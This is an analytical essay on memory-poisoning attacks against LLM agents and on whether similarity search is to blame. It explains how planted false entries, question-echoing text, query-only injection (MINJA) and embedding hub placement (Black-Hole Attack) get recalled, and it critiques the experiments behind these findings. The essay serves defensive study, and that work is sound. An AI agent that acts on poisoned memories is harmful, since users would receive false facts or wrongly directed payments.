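# Is similarity search a fundamental vulnerability of AI memory, and which memory designs reduce it?

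## How does a system with long-term memory decide what to recall?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Each answer depends on the model's fixed parameters and the text that the surrounding software gives it. To let an assistant recall a user's preferences, or let an agent (an assistant that also takes actions, such as sending email) build on earlier jobs, developers add a memory store, which is a collection of texts, called entries, that the system keeps between sessions. When a question comes in, the software selects a few entries and gives them to the model along with the question.

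A memory system recalls only a few entries at a time, mostly to limit how much text the model has to process. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. Giving the model GPT-4o-mini the whole conversation took an average of 16,910 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models process text) per question, compared with 2,520 for the paper's memory system. Most systems choose what to recall by similarity, retrieving the entries closest in subject to the question.

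In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) set out to exploit this reliance on similarity. They planted misleading text in two memory systems and concluded that similarity search is itself "a fundamental and system-level vulnerability". That may be right, but a false entry does damage only if someone gets it into the store and the model then acts on it. Poor checks on what is stored, and a model that too readily accepts what it retrieves, may therefore also be to blame.

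### From remark to payment

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of an entry into six phases. Four of them are enough to follow one entry from start to finish: write, store, retrieve and act. (The survey's name for acting is "execute", and its list also covers sharing between agents and deletion.)

In an invented example, a small company uses an AI assistant for its bookkeeping. In March the owner mentions that payments to a supplier, Tarn Paper, go to the account ending 4417. In the write step, the software turns this remark into an entry. Entries can also come from automatic summaries of a conversation, from web pages and emails that the assistant reads, or from other agents. In the store step, the software indexes the entry for search and may compress it or merge it with older ones. In June the owner asks which account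 Tarn Paper's payments go to, and the software searches the store and retrieves the March entry. The language model that receives the retrieved entries, called the reader model, then answers "4417" or, if it has access to the bank, makes the payment.

Entries can change during storage. Lin and colleagues point out that a false entry may gain authority when the system distils it into a general lesson. They also cite a test in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. When researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

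### Nearness as a number

To compare texts by subject, the software needs them as numbers. An encoder, a smaller model built for the purpose, converts each text into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the text, made so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of nearness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

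cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have 0. The highest possible value is 1. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

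The software then computes this score between the question and each entry and returns the k entries with the highest scores, a method called top-k retrieval. Xu and colleagues mostly used k = 10.

A high score means only that the encoder represents two texts similarly. The formula does not take into account who wrote an entry or whether it is true.

In the Tarn Paper example, suppose someone has added a false entry, called a planted memory, to the store. It echoes the wording of the owner's likely question but gives a different account, ending in 9902. The true entry is a plain bookkeeping note that uses different wording, and a third entry is about office heating. All the scores in this example are invented.

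| Entry | Cosine similarity to the question | Top-1 returns it | Top-2 returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: account ending 9902 | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| True: account ending 4417 | 0.50 | no | yes |
| Unrelated: office heating | 0.40 | no | no |

With k = 1, the reader model receives only the false account number. Even a careful model has no other number to compare it with, so it will give the wrong one unless it refuses to answer or checks elsewhere. With k = 2, it receives both numbers and has to deal with the contradiction. The search still ranks the false entry first, but whether the money goes to the wrong account now depends on the reader model.

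A larger k therefore gives some protection, since an attacker needs ten entries that score above 0.50 to push the true entry out of the top ten. But it also makes it easier for a planted entry to be recalled. If exactly two entries, both honest, scored higher, a clumsier planted entry with a score of 0.45 would be left out at k = 2 but recalled at k = 3.

### Mem0: a model edits the store

Piehl and colleagues attacked two systems, Mem0 and A-mem. Both do a good deal more than file text away and look it up.

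Mem0 is a memory layer that developers attach to an assistant. In the original design, which Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, set out, a language model receives the latest exchange together with a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before it. From the exchange it extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. For each new fact the software then fetches the ten most similar entries in the store, and the model chooses one of four operations:

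- ADD creates a new entry, when nothing equivalent exists.
- UPDATE extends an existing entry with complementary information.
- DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

This design therefore runs similarity search twice, once to decide what the store should contain and once to answer questions. In the Tarn Paper case, the false account number would probably turn up at the editing stage next to the true entry, because both concern the same supplier. The model could then delete the true entry as out of date, which would be worse than ranking it badly because no choice of k could retrieve it.

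Chhikara and colleagues also built a variant that stores facts as a graph, with entities such as people and cities as nodes and relations such as "lives in" connecting them. It marks contradicted relations as invalid but keeps them. Retrieval still starts with embeddings, which the software uses to match the question to nodes and to relations by similarity.

The company behind Mem0 has since dropped the editing scheme. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes an April redesign in which a single model call extracts facts and adds them without changing or deleting existing ones. The company says it made the change because overwriting sometimes erased useful information, such as that a user now living in San Francisco used to live in New York. This reason is unrelated to attackers. For Tarn Paper, both account numbers would now stay in the store, and retrieval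 and the reader model would determine which one is used.

The new version also changes retrieval by combining semantic similarity with keyword and named-entity matching, so the score in Mem0's *Platform* documentation is no longer a pure cosine. It returns ten results by default. The redesign also stores the agent's own statements "with equal weight", where the old version often ignored them. This closes a real gap, since users expect an assistant to remember that it booked their flight. But if the assistant repeats a wrong account number to the owner even once, it may create another entry supporting that number.

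Piehl and colleagues' preprint carries the date 18 February 2026, two months before the redesign, so its Mem0 results presumably concern the older version.

### A-mem: notes that rewrite their neighbours

Xu and colleagues modelled A-mem on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping small linked notes on cards. When a new text arrives, a language model writes keywords, tags and a short description of its context. The encoder then combines the original text and these additions into one embedding, so the model's words help determine the note's position in the embedding space.

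Next the software finds the nearest existing notes by cosine similarity, and the model decides which of them to link to the new one. The model may also rewrite the keywords, tags and context of those neighbours, which Xu and colleagues call "memory evolution". This is meant to make the store better organised as it grows, but it also means one false note can change the labels on accurate ones. The original text of the Tarn Paper note would survive, but the model might rewrite its description to say that the account ending 4417 is an old one.

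When someone asks a question, A-mem embeds it and ranks the stored notes by cosine similarity. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls for every new memory but none during retrieval, which consists of embedding search and following links. A-mem therefore uses a model to evaluate notes only when it stores new memories, before anyone has asked a question that would show why a note matters.

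### Why a memory store is not a library

This kind of search is older than agent memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model consults an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of company manuals, often with the same embeddings and top-k rule. In *AI Meets Brain*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by how they are used. Traditional RAG connects a model to static sources, while an agent's memory keeps taking in new material from the agent's own activity and feedback from its environment.

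A memory store automatically saves material from whatever the agent is handling, so an attacker may not have to get a document past someone who decides what goes in, as they usually would with a library. Lin and colleagues add that a bad entry can be recalled in any number of later sessions. A cluster of slightly biased entries can also shift an agent's behaviour even if no single entry looks bad enough to trigger a filter.

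One difference can work against the attacker. A document library normally indexes text as its author wrote it, apart from cutting it into pieces, whereas Mem0 and A-mem first pass text through a language model, which may paraphrase a planted text or drop it. Results from attacks on document collections may therefore overstate or understate the risk to memory systems.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

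Memory poisoning means planting memories in a store so that they influence later sessions. How alarming a result is depends heavily on what the researchers allowed the attacker to do. The attacker assumed here can get text stored through ordinary channels and guess what users are likely to ask, but cannot directly edit or delete stored entries or alter the model or the search.

Piehl and colleagues assume roughly this. Their attacker sends normal inputs that the system may write to memory, cannot see the stored entries or the search results, and knows only general facts, such as that these systems use embeddings and which encoders are popular. They study two situations. In the first, the attacker has seen past conversations but does not know the coming questions. In the second, the attacker targets a particular question and plants one or two entries that restate it with a false answer. The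 Tarn Paper example is of the second kind, and its question is easy to guess because any company with suppliers will eventually ask where to send payment.

Poisoning a personal assistant through "normal inputs" is harder, however, because the person typing is usually its owner, who has no wish to poison it. An outsider can write to the store only if several people share it or the text arrives some other way, such as in an email that the agent reads. Lin and colleagues distinguish published attacks that require writing directly to a stored collection from those that require only queries and those that require only control of a web page that the agent visits. A success rate measured with one kind of access does not apply to another.

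Under the original Mem0 design, an attacker who could not edit the store directly could still supply text that led the model to delete the true entry.

### Recalled, obeyed, or merely harmful

Researchers measure the success of an attack in different ways. One measure is how often the planted memory is among the k recalled entries, which is the closest to a test of similarity search alone. Another is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended answer or action occurs. A third is utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without attack.

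Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before an attack. After the attack, it recalls a planted memory for 90 of the questions. It gives the attacker's answer to 50, the correct answer to 32, and another wrong answer or none to the remaining 18. The planted memory is recalled 90% of the time, the attack success rate is 50%, and utility retained is 32/80, or 40%. The 90% measures only the search. The gap between 90% and 50% comes from the reader model, and a better reader might widen it without any change to the search.

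A defense can also improve one measure while worsening the other. An assistant that refuses to answer whenever two entries conflict would keep the attack success rate near zero but lose a lot of utility, which would suit an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption. Piehl and colleagues consider this broader harm, defining an effective attack as one that turns a correct answer into an incorrect one.

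All of this assumes that the text got into the store, and researchers often report that step separately. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports an injection success rate above 95% and an attack success rate above 70% for MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries. The article also cites a January 2026 paper on health-record agents, which cautions that MINJA's figures come from idealised conditions. For a different attack, whose main protocol measures writing and later use separately, Lin and colleagues note that the rate of use among memories already stored is not an end-to-end rate. For example, if half of all planted texts reach the store and 60% of those later take effect, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time.

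### Outside the laboratory

The best evidence that people try to manipulate AI memory in practice comes from marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and were typically behind a button that offered to summarise a web page. Microsoft did not publish a success rate, but found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The report covers how such text gets into memory and does not measure recall, so it neither supports nor weakens the case against similarity search.

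So far, the more damaging uses have come mainly from researchers. TechRadar reported demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In July, The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) described an attack that uses a single email. Across 56 test cases with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, working in the background, the attack planted a false memory, concealed the change and influenced a later session in 87.5% of runs. The runs used an isolated benchmark and began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not test whether it would get past spam filters and sender checks.

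So far, reports of actual break-ins describe attacks other than memory poisoning. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises the security organisation OWASP's round-up for the third quarter of 2026. None of the three incidents it highlights is a case of memory poisoning, although one group of software worms did exploit configuration files belonging to AI coding assistants. O'Flaherty's (2026) *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, published in November, still presented the technique as something researchers are warning about.

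The small number of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a victim would be unlikely to notice. The Hacker News points out that few users open the files where an agent stores its memories, and that an agent running on a schedule in the background often sends no message.

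## What is the evidence that similarity search is to blame?

With so few real cases to study, the case against similarity search rests on experiments, and mainly on *ER-MIA*. When Piehl and colleagues call the vulnerability "fundamental", they could mean three different things:

- The weakness is widespread, meaning that the memory systems people use today share it.
- The weakness is inherent, meaning that any search that ranks entries by nearness can be made to recall planted text, however well the rest of the system works.
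- Similarity search is sufficient for harm, meaning that once it recalls a planted memory, the damage follows whatever the write step and the reader model do.

If the weakness is widespread but not inherent, developers might be able to remove it by building a better system that still uses similarity search. If it is inherent, they would need another kind of search. And if recall alone is enough to cause harm, a more careful reader model won't help.

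### The experiment

Piehl and colleagues tested Mem0 (the older version, which edits its own store) and A-mem on LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations. For each conversation, they let the system build its store normally, fed in planted texts through the same channel, and then asked the benchmark's questions. The system recalled ten entries for each question. They repeated this with three fairly small open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and GPT-oss (20 billion).

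In one group of attacks, the attacker does not know the questions. Each planted text starts from a true entry and keeps most of its wording, so that its embedding is close to that entry's. Some of these texts deny that any information on the subject exists or tell the model to deny it, and others contradict the entry. Two other kinds are nearly meaningless because one garbles the letters and the other shuffles the words. The remaining attacks plant false answers to questions that the attacker knows.

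The main score is F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With Llama 3.2, the attacks lowered average F1 by these amounts:

| Planted text | Mem0 | A-mem |
|---|---|---|
| General denial that information exists | −72.9% | −13.9% |
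| Forceful instruction to deny it | −71.5% | −27.1% |
| Contradiction of a true entry | −50.1% | −10.1% |
| Garbled letters | −44.3% | −9.1% |
| Shuffled words | −38.4% | −6.3% |
| One false answer per targeted question | −44.1% | −40.2% |

Most of the A-mem drops are about two points smaller when recomputed from the paper's own scores, which doesn't change the conclusion. Combining two or three kinds of planted text cut Mem0's F1 by 55% to 88%. Across both systems and all three models, one planted memory per targeted question reduced it by 40% to 52%, and two reduced it by 47% to 62%.

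These are big losses, but F1 is a crude way to measure them because it scores the words a reply shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to the Tarn Paper question from the bookkeeping example is "account ending 4417". The reply "Payments to Tarn Paper go to the account ending 4417" has an F1 of 0.46. The same sentence with 9902 instead still gets 0.31, although it would send the money to the wrong place. A reply that no information is available gets close to zero. So denials may look more damaging than contradictions partly because they share fewer words with the reference answer.

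The scores were also low before any attack. Mem0 with Llama 3.2 had an overall F1 of 23.6 out of 100 and exactly matched the reference answer on only 12% of the simplest questions. The company behind Mem0 reports 71.4 for its old version on the same benchmark, but on its own platform and with more lenient grading, in which a judge assesses the answer. Low starting scores make odd results possible. On LoCoMo's open-domain questions, for example, A-mem's F1 with Llama 3.2 rose under attack, from 9.0 to 12.1 with one planted memory per question and 14.1 with two.

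The paper's attack success rates are even harder to interpret. One version counts an attack as successful if a question's F1 falls at all. By that measure, contradictions succeeded against A-mem with GPT-oss in 44% of cases, but they lowered average F1 by only 2.4%. Other answers must have improved by nearly as much as these got worse, so much of the measured success is probably ordinary variation in how the model words its answers.

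### How much text the attacker planted

When the attacker does not know the questions, Piehl and colleagues plant one text for every true entry, which doubles the store. Their combined attacks plant several per true entry, so planted memories outnumber true ones. These details, from their appendix on implementation, do not match their statement that the attacks need only "a small number" of planted memories relative to the size of the store.

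This means the recall figures don't prove that the attack exploits similarity. In the Mem0 tests of this kind, with ten entries recalled, at least one planted memory appeared for 98.2 to 99.8% of questions. If half the store consists of planted memories, ten entries picked at random would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time, though Mem0's editing may have altered the proportions somewhat.

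The attacks on known questions are much better evidence, and the clearest in the paper, that similarity search itself helps the attacker. In these attacks, planted memories made up roughly 10% of the store, by the paper's estimate. Ten random picks would include a planted memory about 65% of the time, while Mem0's search recalled one for 98.6% of questions. Text that restates a question has an advantage in a search for entries similar to that question.

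The attacks that double the size of the memory store also require access to past conversations. The experiment even builds each planted text from a true entry in the store, which the attacker is not supposed to see. An attacker who has read everything a user told an assistant, and can add as much again to its memory, has already got past most of the protection the user might have hoped for.

The number of legitimate memories in the store can greatly affect how well an attack works. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested a different attack on agents that work with health records, and found that existing legitimate memories "dramatically reduce attack effectiveness". An experiment that plants one false entry for every true one removes most of this protection.

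Piehl and colleagues also varied the number of recalled entries. Going from ten to twenty raised Mem0's overall F1 from 23.6 to 26.1 when there was no attack (it slipped to 25.6 at thirty). Under attack, more entries did not help:

| Planted text in Mem0 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| General denial | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Contradiction | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
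| False answer to the question | 12.0 | 11.1 | 10.2 |

They conclude that a larger k makes the system more vulnerable. But the drops in score are small, and it matters more that the scores did not recover. If planted memories had only pushed the true entries out of the top ten, recalling thirty should have brought many of them back and improved some answers. Since the answers didn't improve, either the reader model had the true entries and failed to use them, or the true entries were no longer in the store.

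### Why Mem0 lost so much more

Both systems ranked entries by cosine similarity and recalled ten, yet general denials hurt Mem0 about five times as much as they hurt A-mem. Something other than the use of similarity search must explain the difference. The systems used different encoders, but no evidence in the paper or elsewhere suggests that this could explain so large a gap.

Piehl and colleagues offer three likely explanations but do not test them separately. Mem0 keeps its entries in a flat list, where planted memories compete directly with true ones. Mem0 also has an editing step that lets a model change or delete true entries. A-mem's structured notes and links, by contrast, may dilute the influence of any single planted memory.

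The editing step looks the most important. In the experiment, every planted text arrived after the true entry it imitated, and the two were so similar that the old Mem0 would bring up the true entry for editing. The same model edited the entries and later answered the questions. In the main tests, this was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. A model that small could easily corrupt a true entry when given a garbled near-copy of it.

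The results for shuffled words fit this explanation. Shuffling reorders an entry's words without changing them, so the planted text contains no false claim and even includes much of the right answer. Mem0 still lost 38% of its F1, compared with 6% for A-mem, which keeps the original text of its notes. Some of that loss could come from the reader model misreading the shuffled text, but both systems used the same reader.

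Mem0's editing also damaged true entries when nobody was attacking it. *MemTrace* (2026) found updates that stayed on topic but silently changed the facts. In one case, an entry about an artwork that someone had made "last week" ended up dated to October instead of August. The paper's analysis of Mem0 was generated automatically, so it is better evidence that such errors happen than of how common they are.

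*MemDoctor* (2026) deliberately caused errors in the memory of an agent that handles both images and text, to see how they affected its later answers. When an update lost information, the agent answered wrongly in 45% of cases, compared with none in the matching controls. The estimate is very imprecise because there were only 11 such cases, and the paper's interval for the difference runs from 17 to 80 percentage points.

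None of this proves that overwriting caused Mem0's losses. Counting the true entries left in the store after each attack would have largely settled the question, but Piehl and colleagues report only how often Mem0 recalled planted ones. If overwriting is the main cause, similarity search still played a part, because it determined which true entries the editor received. But the damage would have happened at the write step, and a system that never let a new text alter an old one would avoid it.

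The redesigned Mem0 works that way, but according to its migration guide, it does not reprocess existing entries, so anything the old version overwrote stays lost. *ER-MIA* does not show how the new version would perform under the same attacks.

### A test without the editor

No one appears to have rerun *ER-MIA*. The closest thing to a replication is an experiment in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), which avoids several of *ER-MIA*'s problems. The system stored each exchange of a conversation as its own entry, and the attacker could not change or delete existing entries. Retrieval used plain similarity search with k = 15, and the reader model was Claude Sonnet 5, which is far more capable than the models in *ER-MIA*.

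For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, another benchmark of long chat histories, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary language. The model had the question and the true answer, but did not tune its wording against the search. These 360 planted memories made up 1.2% of all entries.

Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. For every question, the search retrieved all three planted memories, which filled three of the fifteen places (20%) in the recalled text, and ranked one of them first. The planted memories were closer to the question than the genuine evidence by 0.32 in cosine similarity, a very large margin.

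This rules out the explanation that *ER-MIA*'s results depend on a weak model, a flood of planted text or an editor that destroys the true evidence. A handful of planted entries can do great damage in a large store if they are about the user's question. The relevant measure is therefore the number of planted entries that compete with the true evidence for that question, since their share of the whole store can overstate or understate the risk.

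But three planted memories can displace at most the three lowest-scoring of the fifteen entries that the search would otherwise have recalled. In a related test without planted memories, the same search found the needed evidence for 99% of questions. So the reader model probably still received the true answer most of the time and either chose the false one or failed to choose between them. It also had little basis for telling them apart, because the planted exchanges looked like ordinary conversation and had timestamps like the genuine ones.

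Retrieving more entries can lower accuracy even without an attack. In Karunanidhi's clean tests, accuracy on questions that combine several sessions fell from 74% to 61% when k was raised from 15 to 50, because the reader counted things that only looked relevant. Planted text may therefore not explain every error that appears when a system retrieves more entries.

Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the memory software in this experiment, but the results reflect poorly on the product, which makes bias in its favor less likely. The paper's larger limitation as evidence against similarity search is that it tests no other search method.

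### Which kind of "fundamental"?

*ER-MIA*'s results for A-mem with GPT-oss are evidence against its claim that embedding similarity alone "is sufficient" to cause harmful retrieval and reasoning failures. In that setup, the three attacks made without knowledge of the questions lowered F1 by only 2.4 to 4.7%, even though the experiment had planted a near-copy of every true entry. The paper does not report what A-mem retrieved, but with so much planted text in the store, its search could hardly have avoided retrieving some. The planted memories must have reached the reader model often and mostly failed to mislead it.

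The damage clearly depended on which model read the memories. On A-mem, forceful instructions reduced performance by 27% with Llama 3.2, 22% with Gemma 3 and under 5% with GPT-oss. But when the planted memory instead gave a plausible answer to the exact question, performance with GPT-oss fell by 48%. A model that ignores a strange instruction in its memory can still accept a false fact, because the fact looks less suspicious.

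Newer and larger models are not reliably better at resisting memory poisoning. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of memory poisoning, without defenses. The models gave the attacker's intended response in 55 to 67% of cases, and GPT-5 had the highest rate. A poisoned memory is therefore not always sufficient for an attack to succeed, but developers have little reason to expect that the next reader model will solve the problem.

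The claim that the weakness is widespread has better support. Attacks on known questions hurt both systems that Piehl and colleagues tested, with every reader model, and Karunanidhi found the same weakness experimentally in a third. Piehl and colleagues go further and call similarity-based retrieval "a design shared by all existing long-term memory systems", but they tested only two, and the description no longer quite fits Mem0, whose new search also uses keywords and names. A memory store that ranks entries mainly by similarity probably has this problem, but would not necessarily lose 70% of its accuracy.

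*ER-MIA* could not have settled whether the weakness is inherent, because every test uses similarity search and there is nothing to compare it with. The paper's definition of an attack requires every planted memory to be close to a true entry or to the question. Piehl and colleagues say that this isolates similarity-based retrieval as the cause, but showing that would require also testing a different retrieval method. A keyword search, for example, might also favour text that repeats the question's words.

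There is still a good argument, independent of the experiment, that the vulnerability is inherent to similarity search. Cosine similarity doesn't measure truth, so it can't be used to distinguish false texts from true ones. But this would count against similarity search in particular only if some other practical search method could distinguish them, or if similarity search gave attackers an unusually large advantage.

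The paper's suggested defenses also imply a wider set of causes than its conclusion does. They include changing how systems write, update and retrieve entries, and labelling entries so that the reader model treats them as evidence and not as orders. Promptfoo's *Retrieval Memory Injection*, an entry in the software company's catalogue of vulnerabilities, has since repeated the paper's finding without adding a test of its own. Its description attributes the problem to reliance on similarity "without sufficient semantic validation or conflict resolution", which is a narrower and more defensible claim.

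A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could freeze one store with its planted memories, so that no editor can alter it, and give the same questions to the same reader model while changing only the search. They would need to report how often each search recalled the true entry and how often it recalled the planted one. Neither *ER-MIA* nor Karunanidhi's experiment included such a test.

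## How can a false memory come out nearer to a question than the true one?

One weakness of similarity search would show up in many other kinds of search too, and it follows directly from how they score entries.

### The false twin

In the bookkeeping example, the true entry says that payments to Tarn Paper go to the account ending 4417. A false version could be identical except with 9902 in place of 4417. The owner's question asks which account the payments go to and contains neither number, so it favours neither version. The encoder will give the two texts slightly different embeddings, but the difference has little to do with the question and is about as likely to raise the false version's score as to lower it. Nearly every true entry could be altered this way to produce a false one that ranks about as well.

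A stricter version of the argument makes no assumptions about encoders, only that an entry's score depends on nothing but the question and the entry's text. Suppose two companies have identical memory stores, each containing both versions of the entry, but the supplier's account really ends in 4417 at one company and 9902 at the other. If both companies ask the same question, each version gets the same score at both, so whichever version the search ranks first, one company gets the wrong number at the top.

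This holds for any score that depends only on the question and the text. Keyword search, for example, scores entries by the words they share with the question. The question contains neither account number, so swapping the numbers doesn't change the score. A relevance reranker, a second model that processes the question and an entry together and rates how well they match, has the same limitation. It may detect far more than an encoder does, but it still can't determine which account belongs to the supplier. To do better, a system needs other information, such as where an entry came from, what the other entries contain or what the bank has on record.

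The argument is weaker for public facts. An encoder that learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia might give a lower score to a text that names Sydney as the capital. But much of what a memory store holds is private or recent, so it was not in any encoder's training data.

A twin can also at best tie with the original. If an attacker plants ten twins and the eleven versions are ranked in random order, top-10 retrieval leaves out the true entry only when it comes last, which happens one time in eleven. Otherwise, the reader model receives the real account number along with nine false ones.

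To displace the true entry reliably, an attacker needs text that scores higher. Text phrased like the question usually does, because people don't store their notes as the questions they will later ask. The true entry in the earlier example had a cosine similarity of 0.50, which means its embedding was 60 degrees from the question's. If a false text at the same angle also echoed the question, and its embedding moved halfway towards the question's, the angle would shrink to 30 degrees and the score would rise to 0.87. Real encoders don't average texts this neatly, but echoing the question still tends to raise the score. Karunanidhi's planted exchanges scored 0.32 higher than the genuine evidence.

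### Writing to the store and guessing the question

No score of this kind can reliably keep false entries out of the results, but an attacker still has to get them into the store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which text enters an agent's memory, and nine weaknesses in models, system prompts and agent software that make those channels exploitable. Agents that wrote to memory and recalled from it more aggressively were easier to exploit, so a developer who makes an assistant better at remembering may also make it easier to poison.

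The attacker must also guess roughly what the user will ask. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that after a text was planted for one question, the system still correctly answered a second question that drew on the same knowledge but was not a paraphrase of the first. Similarly, a planted false account number might mislead an owner who asks where to send a payment, but not one who asks whether last month's transfer went to the right place. The paper also presents a more general version of the attack, designed to overcome this limitation.

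### Planting for a known question

The classic measurements come from document collections. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) used three standard question sets with collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They picked 100 questions from each set, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The search retrieved five texts at a time, so planted texts could fill every place.

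Each cell below gives the share of those five places that planted texts filled, then the attack success rate with Google's PaLM 2 as the reader model.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself, with no answer | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| A passage supporting the wrong answer | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| The same kind of passage, plus the question's wording | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

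The passages in the middle row are the most like ordinary misinformation, because GPT-4 wrote them to support the wrong answer without tailoring them to the search. On HotpotQA they still took nearly every place in the search results, ahead of 5.2 million genuine texts, perhaps because its questions combine several facts and few genuine passages match the whole question. On the other two datasets they took between a third and a half of the places, and adding the question's wording to the passages roughly doubled that share.

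Repeating the question without answering it got a text recalled every time but almost never produced the attacker's answer. Strings of random characters tuned to the encoder did no better, with success rates of 1 to 3%. So a text has to be near the question to be recalled, but it also has to contain an answer that the model will accept. (These texts must have done some harm anyway, since they left the model with no real evidence, but the attack success rate does not count that.)

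A developer would gain little from keeping the choice of encoder secret, because knowing it made little difference to the attack. When Zou and colleagues let the attacker use the encoder's parameters to tune the planted texts, those texts took slightly more places in the search results, but the success rate with PaLM 2 stayed the same on Natural Questions and fell on the other two question sets, from 99% to 94% on HotpotQA. The simpler attack, which doesn't use the parameters, succeeded for 83 to 100% of questions across the three encoders they tried.

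The setup favours the attacker. With five planted texts and five retrieval places, the reader model often received no genuine text, whereas Karunanidhi's planted memories took three of fifteen places. The reader models also dated from 2023 and early 2024.

### Agents that learn from past jobs

*AgentPoison* (2024) applied the idea to three kinds of agent. Its planted memories take effect when a request contains a trigger phrase, which moves the request's embedding into a small, separate region where the planted memories are the nearest entries. Dong, Xu and colleagues object in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) that such an attacker must be able to edit the memory directly and get the trigger into other people's requests. Someone with that much access would often have easier ways to do damage.

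Their own attack, MINJA, needs neither. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that shares one memory across all its users. The agent saves past requests together with its reasoning steps. For each new request, it retrieves the three to five records with the most similar requests and uses them as examples. The attacker only sends requests, written so that the agent stores records in which a task about one patient, drug or product turns into a task about another.

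This is almost a pure case of the false twin. The search compares the new request only with the stored requests, so the false reasoning steps in a record don't affect its score. Dong and colleagues also found that planted and genuine records were too mixed together in the embedding space for a simple similarity filter to separate them.

The tests covered agents for online shopping, health records and multiple-choice exam questions, using GPT-4 and in some cases GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to store a record succeeded, and the agents followed the planted reasoning in 76.8% of later test requests. The latter rate ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

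Dong and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on the details of the search. They ran the health-records agent with six different encoders and found the attack stable across all of them. They then added random noise to the shopping agent's embeddings, which lowered the attack success rate only from 97.8% to 95.6%. But if this agent's 384-number embeddings have length 1, the noise was small enough to leave each one with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to its original. The result for the six encoders is better evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one product.

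The number of honest records mattered more, at least on the hospital database MIMIC-III. As honest requests increased from 25 to 100, with the attacker's effort unchanged, the attack's success rate there fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on a second hospital database and hardly changed in the shopping test. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III requests are short and structured similarly for every patient, so honest records about other patients compete for the same few places in the search results. A busy memory store may therefore have some protection, but the other two results show that this protection is unreliable.

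MINJA's biggest assumption is that users share one memory store. If each user had a separate store, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

### Text that is near to everything

Some points in an embedding space, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. An attacker who stored a false memory at a hub could reach users without guessing what they will ask.

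Hubs arise because embeddings do not spread evenly in all directions. Take n entries whose embeddings x₁, …, xₙ all have length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two of them is just their product xᵢ · xⱼ. Let m be their mean:

m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, they would cancel out and m would have length 0. In practice they lean to one side, and m has some length |m| between 0 and 1. Pick two entries at random, allowing the same one twice. Their average cosine similarity is

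(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ = m · m = |m|²

Now take the direction of the mean itself, h = m/|m|. Its average cosine similarity to the entries is

(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ · h = m · m / |m| = |m|

Since |m| is less than 1, it is larger than |m|². If |m| = 0.5, two random entries have an average similarity of 0.25, while a planted vector pointing in the mean direction has an average similarity of 0.50 to the entries.

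Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this fact to build the Black-Hole Attack in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. They derived the same relation for a single question. If the question's cosine similarity to the mean direction is η, that similarity exceeds the question's average similarity to the entries by (1 − |m|)η. With three common encoders, they measured a gap of 0.23 or 0.24. The gap in the example above is 0.25, which is also the largest average gap that these formulas allow.

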